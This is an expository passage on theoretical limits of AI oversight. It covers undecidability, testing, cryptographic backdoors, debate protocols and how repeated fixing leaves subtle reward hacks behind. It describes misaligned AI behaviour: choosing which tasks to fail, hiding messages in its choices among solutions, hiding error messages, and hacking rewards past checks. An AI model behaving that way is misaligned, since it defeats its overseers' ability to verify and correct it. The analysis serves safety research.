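Beigi and colleagues could see their model's true pass rate collapse because they had a complete set of tests to compare with the flawed set. Developers with a complete set would normally train on it. Without one, they can still analyse the trained system's code, test it on samples, or use other AI systems to help find its faults.

### What undecidability rules out

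Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program ever produces a harmful output. The same is true of any other property of what a program does, if some programs have the property and others don't.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the theorem to AI. They assume we already have a program that correctly marks any single output as acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose there were also a verifier that could read any AI system's code and correctly determine whether all its outputs are acceptable. We could then write a system that runs the verifier on its own code, then produces an unacceptable output if the result is "safe" and only acceptable outputs if the result is "unsafe". The verifier would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

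The theorem is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because it rules out only a single method that works for all programs. A verifier that is never wrong but sometimes returns "don't know" is still possible, and it might give a definite answer for most systems that developers want to build. The theorem also does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe.

Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building systems from components with proven properties. If every component has a property, and every permitted way of combining components preserves it, then every system built this way has the property. In their simplest design, a judge checks each output of a neural network, and a filter replaces any output the judge rejects with a fixed acceptable one. The system is then safe by the judge's standard, whatever the network does.

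The filter can act only if the network finishes its computation. A single pass through an ordinary network always finishes, but an agent that runs a network in a loop may never stop. Melo and colleagues propose forcing every system to stop, for example with a step counter, and claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. But this holds only if the number of possible inputs is also finite. For example, a program could take a number $n$, run a second program for $n$ steps, and misbehave if the second program has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever misbehaves means deciding whether the second program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do for all programs.

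Real systems have limited memory and accept inputs of limited length, so in principle someone could check every case. In practice there are far too many, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 words. Melo and colleagues accept that checking may be intractable, and suggest restricting systems to a manageable scale such as $2^{80}$. Even at that scale, a million computers that each checked a billion cases a second would need 38 years.

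The filter avoids this exhaustive search, but it relies entirely on the judge. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. If the judge is a set of unit tests, for instance, the filter will approve a program that stores the expected answers. The design guarantees only that outputs meet the proxy's standard, and a reward-hacking system's outputs already meet it.

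### What testing can miss

Developers who can't check every input can test a random sample. If a system passes 3,000 random tests, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 inputs of the kind they sampled. But a system that misbehaves only when its input contains one particular phrase will pass every test without that phrase.

A backdoor is a modification that makes a system behave differently when it receives a particular input, called a trigger. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AISI, warns that it might be impossible to detect a backdoor before the system encounters the trigger. It recommends a 2022 result by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who proved, roughly, that someone who controls a model's training can hide behaviour in it that no efficient testing procedure can find. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems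 are infeasible to solve, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. If testers can also read the model's parameters, the result holds only for particular kinds of model.

The theorem concerns behaviour that someone deliberately hides using a secret other people don't know. Ordinary hacks earned reward during training, so developers can look for them in the situations that occurred there. The theorem rules out an efficient test that finds every hidden behaviour in every model, but it doesn't show that ordinary hacks are undetectable.

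AISI asks whether such hardness results would still hold for a model made of a small, understandable circuit that calls on other parts nobody understands in detail. Most encryption needs large circuits, so a small one might have less room to hide anything. Preventing harm may also be easier than detecting a backdoor. Melo and colleagues' filter would block a bad output from an undiscovered backdoor if the judge classified the output as bad.

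### Errors that a system chooses

Even an accurate error rate can be misleading. Suppose a system does a million tasks, of which 100 are critical, and makes mistakes on 1 task in 1,000. If its 1,000 mistakes fall at random, on average 0.1 of them affect a critical task. A second system that chose where to fail could get all 100 critical tasks wrong and everything else right. Its error rate would be 1 in 10,000, so it would look ten times more reliable than the first.

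For this reason, AISI expects accidental mistakes to do less harm than intentional ones. Standard learning theorems bound the average error, so they allow both kinds of mistake.

A system could also do harm without making any errors. When a task has many correct solutions, a misaligned system could consistently pick the ones that serve some other purpose. UK AISI calls this an "exploitable search problem". The system might write working programs that are easy to attack later, or hide messages in its choices. If each of 1,000 programs has 16 equally good versions, choosing among them can convey 4,000 bits.

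One proposed remedy is to make the system choose at random between equally good solutions, but this is hard to enforce. If developers accepted only answers whose text produces a certain hash (a short code computed from the text), the system could keep rewording its preferred solution until the hash matched, as AISI points out.

### Helping the judge with a debate

A judge who can't evaluate a long answer may be able to evaluate one disputed detail of it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that submits a large change to a piece of software. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function, and the second disputes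 a single step that uses a library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

Complexity theory can measure how much debate could help a judge. Suppose the length of the judge's computations can grow only polynomially with the size of the question, meaning no faster than some fixed power of it. Working alone, the judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one helper supplies a proof, the judge can confirm "yes" answers to problems in NP. With two debaters who have unlimited computing power and argue perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. According to Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, allowing cross-examination extends this to NEXP,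 which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

Board games show where this power comes from. If a game lasts 40 moves with 30 choices at each, there are about $10^{59}$ ways to play it. A judge can't examine them all to find out whether White can force a win. But if one debater plays White and the other plays Black, both perfectly, the judge only has to see who wins that one game.

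### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest debater can sometimes make an argument whose flaw an honest debater can't find. Suppose that a huge number is the product of two large primes, and that Alice claims it is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor, which she can do without knowing the factors herself. Bob can run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. But to show which one, he would have to find a factor, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently.

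This is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can find the false one. If Bob can only guess which of ten subclaims is false, and must guess correctly six times in a row, he exposes the flaw in one debate out of a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the problem also arose unprompted in earlier debate experiments. A previous protocol avoided it by making the debater write out the complete argument, but that gives up debate's main advantage, that the judge only has to examine a small part.

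In the new protocol, Alice, the prover, splits the question into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each, so he doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low. Suppose Bob knows that exactly one of ten subclaims is false but not which, and the judge can check any one of them directly. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. She can't find the false subclaim either, so she gains nothing on average.

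If all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, the same bet gains her 0.1 every time, so she does better by being honest. But the gain shrinks as the argument gets longer. In a proof with 1,000 steps, Bob could pretend that exactly one step is wrong and give each a 99.9% chance of being right. He would then reject the whole proof and lose only 0.001.

### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

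The theorem therefore depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. An argument is $\rho$-stable if the conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong. Suppose that 800 out of 1,200 studies found that a drug works. At least 200 of those 800 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being overturned, even if the errors tend to occur together. This argument has $\rho = 4$. In a proof with 1,200 steps, a 1% chance of error at each step could make it certain that some step is wrong.

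For a debate of depth $d$, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on Alice's average payoff:

$$\text{honest Alice} \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}, \qquad \text{any Alice} \le \frac{\Pr(\text{her answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

The first bound holds against any Bob, but assumes that Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument. The second holds even if Alice obfuscates, but requires a suitable Bob, who needs more computing power to make $\eta$ smaller. Together, the bounds imply that an Alice who is right on 90% of questions earns at most 90% of the amount guaranteed to an honest one, plus $\eta$, so training for the highest payoff favours correct answers. An Alice who knows the truth but has only an unstable argument for it may lose. The researchers regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an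 obfuscated one.

A further theorem shows that Alice is right more than $1-5\epsilon$ of the time if training reaches an approximate equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it. To guarantee 95% accuracy with $\rho = 4$, depth 5 and ten subclaims per round, the theorem requires the following:

- Alice must know all the answers, and her argument must be stable, on all but about 2 questions in a million.
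- The guaranteed payoff for honesty is only 1/4,096, so training has to detect very small differences.
- The bound on the size of Bob's program, relative to Alice's, contains a factor of about $2 \times 10^{20}$.

That factor is an upper bound, and a much smaller Bob might be good enough. AISI lists reducing the factor as an open problem. But because of the factor, we should read the claim that Bob needs only "comparable" effort as complexity theorists would, treating the number of subclaims as a constant.

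The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it on the questions for which we want debate. Ordinary training would have to find him some other way. (The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the researchers found and fixed the error, and the revision of July 2026 has the corrected version.)

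Even at equilibrium, the guarantee holds only on average across questions, so the remaining 5% of errors could fall on the questions that matter most. It also assumes that the human judgements at the end of each debate are correct, but AISI calls systematic human error "a major problem". Exploration hacking, discussed earlier, could also prevent training from reaching equilibrium.

Experimental support is still limited. UK AISI says that experiments with language models have mostly used protocols similar to the original one, and that researchers have struggled to show benefits beyond a minimal two-turn exchange.

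### The cost of reaching agreement

If a system and its overseers could simply exchange information until they agreed on how good each outcome was, the overseers might not need a debate. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, works out how much they would have to exchange. In the model, $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, have different initial beliefs about $M$ objectives. They send each other messages until every pair of agents agrees on the expected value of every objective to within $\varepsilon$, with high probability. In the worst case, this takes at least on the order of

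$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

With 1,000 objectives, ten agents and a logarithm of 10, that is about a million bits, ignoring a constant factor. Computers can exchange this much almost instantly, but people who provide one bit per judgement would have to make a million judgements. The amount of communication becomes prohibitive only if $M$ is enormous, as it would be with a separate objective for every possible state of the world.

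Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives instead. That conclusion depends on human values consisting of a huge number of separate objectives. The theorem shows that agreement is this hard for some objectives and initial beliefs, but human values may be easier to agree on, because agreeing about one often helps people agree about another. For example, people don't need a separate discussion for each way of breaking a promise.

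For a narrower class of protocols, Nayebi proves a bound that also grows with the number of possible states, $D$:

$$M N^2\big(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\nu$ measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. In these protocols, each bit can change the relative likelihood of two states only by a limited factor, and the agents first construct a shared starting belief in a particular way. With one objective, two agents, $\nu = 0.1$ and the 125 trillion three-word texts from earlier, the bound is about 50 trillion bits. Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement eventually, so the task is expensive but not impossible.

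Agreement doesn't guarantee that the agents are right. The assistant that hid its error messages could reach perfect agreement with a judge who misread the log. So these bounds measure the resources that one kind of check requires, and a system that passed it could still be hacking its reward.

The paper also describes reward hacking as "globally inevitable" when there are many possible states and few samples, because the samples miss rare states with high losses. A hack in a missed state could go unnoticed, but whether a particular system hacks there depends on what its training reinforced. Nayebi advises concentrating oversight on safety-critical cases instead of spreading it evenly. In the example with a million tasks, suppose critical tasks made up half of the tests. An overall error rate of 1 in 1,000 would then mean the system failed at most 1 in 500 critical ones. That would be much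 more reassuring, as long as the developers knew which tasks were critical and the system couldn't distinguish a test from real work.

### What repeated fixes leave behind

In practice, developers look for hacks, fix the ones they find, and look again. Suppose a system has 100 possible hacks. Eighty are obvious, and each round of checking catches 95% of those that remain. The other 20 are subtle, and each round catches 10% of those that remain.

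| Round | Hacks caught | Conspicuous hacks left | Subtle hacks left | Subtle share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 78 | 4 | 18 | 82% |
| 2 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 16.2 | 99% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.01 | 14.6 | almost 100% |

Each round leaves the system with fewer hacks. But the number caught falls much faster than the number left, so developers who judge their progress by how little they find will be too confident. After the third round, they might think the system is nearly free of hacks when about 15 remain.

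Repeated fixing is a form of selection, since a hack survives if the check misses it. Let $\mu$ be the average chance that a round catches a hack, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of that chance between hacks. After one round, the average for the surviving hacks is

$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}.$$

In the example, the average falls from 78% to 25%. It falls whenever some hacks are easier to catch than others, even if the system never tries to hide anything.

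A second team of checkers doesn't necessarily reveal the problem. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. If two independent teams each made a first check of the system, each would find 78 hacks, and about 72 would be on both lists. The ecologists' formula then gives a total of $78 \times 78 / 72.4 \approx 84$ hacks. The teams have found almost 84 between them, so hardly any seem to be left, but about 16 remain. The estimate is too low because both teams tend to miss the same subtle hacks.

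UK AISI notes that developers correct reward hacking by repairing the training environments that allow it, and that this is likely to leave the harder-to-catch hacks untouched. It lists this process as an open problem, asking whether anyone can model it theoretically and whether the resulting systems will develop increasingly complex hacks. It suggests that statistical analysis of Goodhart's law and deliberately flawed benchmarks could help predict what happens.

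The calculation above covers only the simplest case, in which the list of hacks is fixed. Training can also produce new hacks. UK AISI cites work by Baker and colleagues, who found that some ways of supervising a model's reasoning lead to hacks that are increasingly hard to spot. In a small example of the same effect, Uesato and colleagues' apple-collecting agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time. A list of remaining hacks also wouldn't show whether a system still knows how to hack, as Beigi and colleagues' model did after better tests.

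Developers can get a less biased estimate of reward hacking by reserving one check that they never use to decide what to fix. Repairs then select for hacks that evade the reserved check only to the extent that it misses the same hacks that the other checks miss. But if the reserved check finds hacks, the developers must either leave them unfixed or fix them and design a new check.
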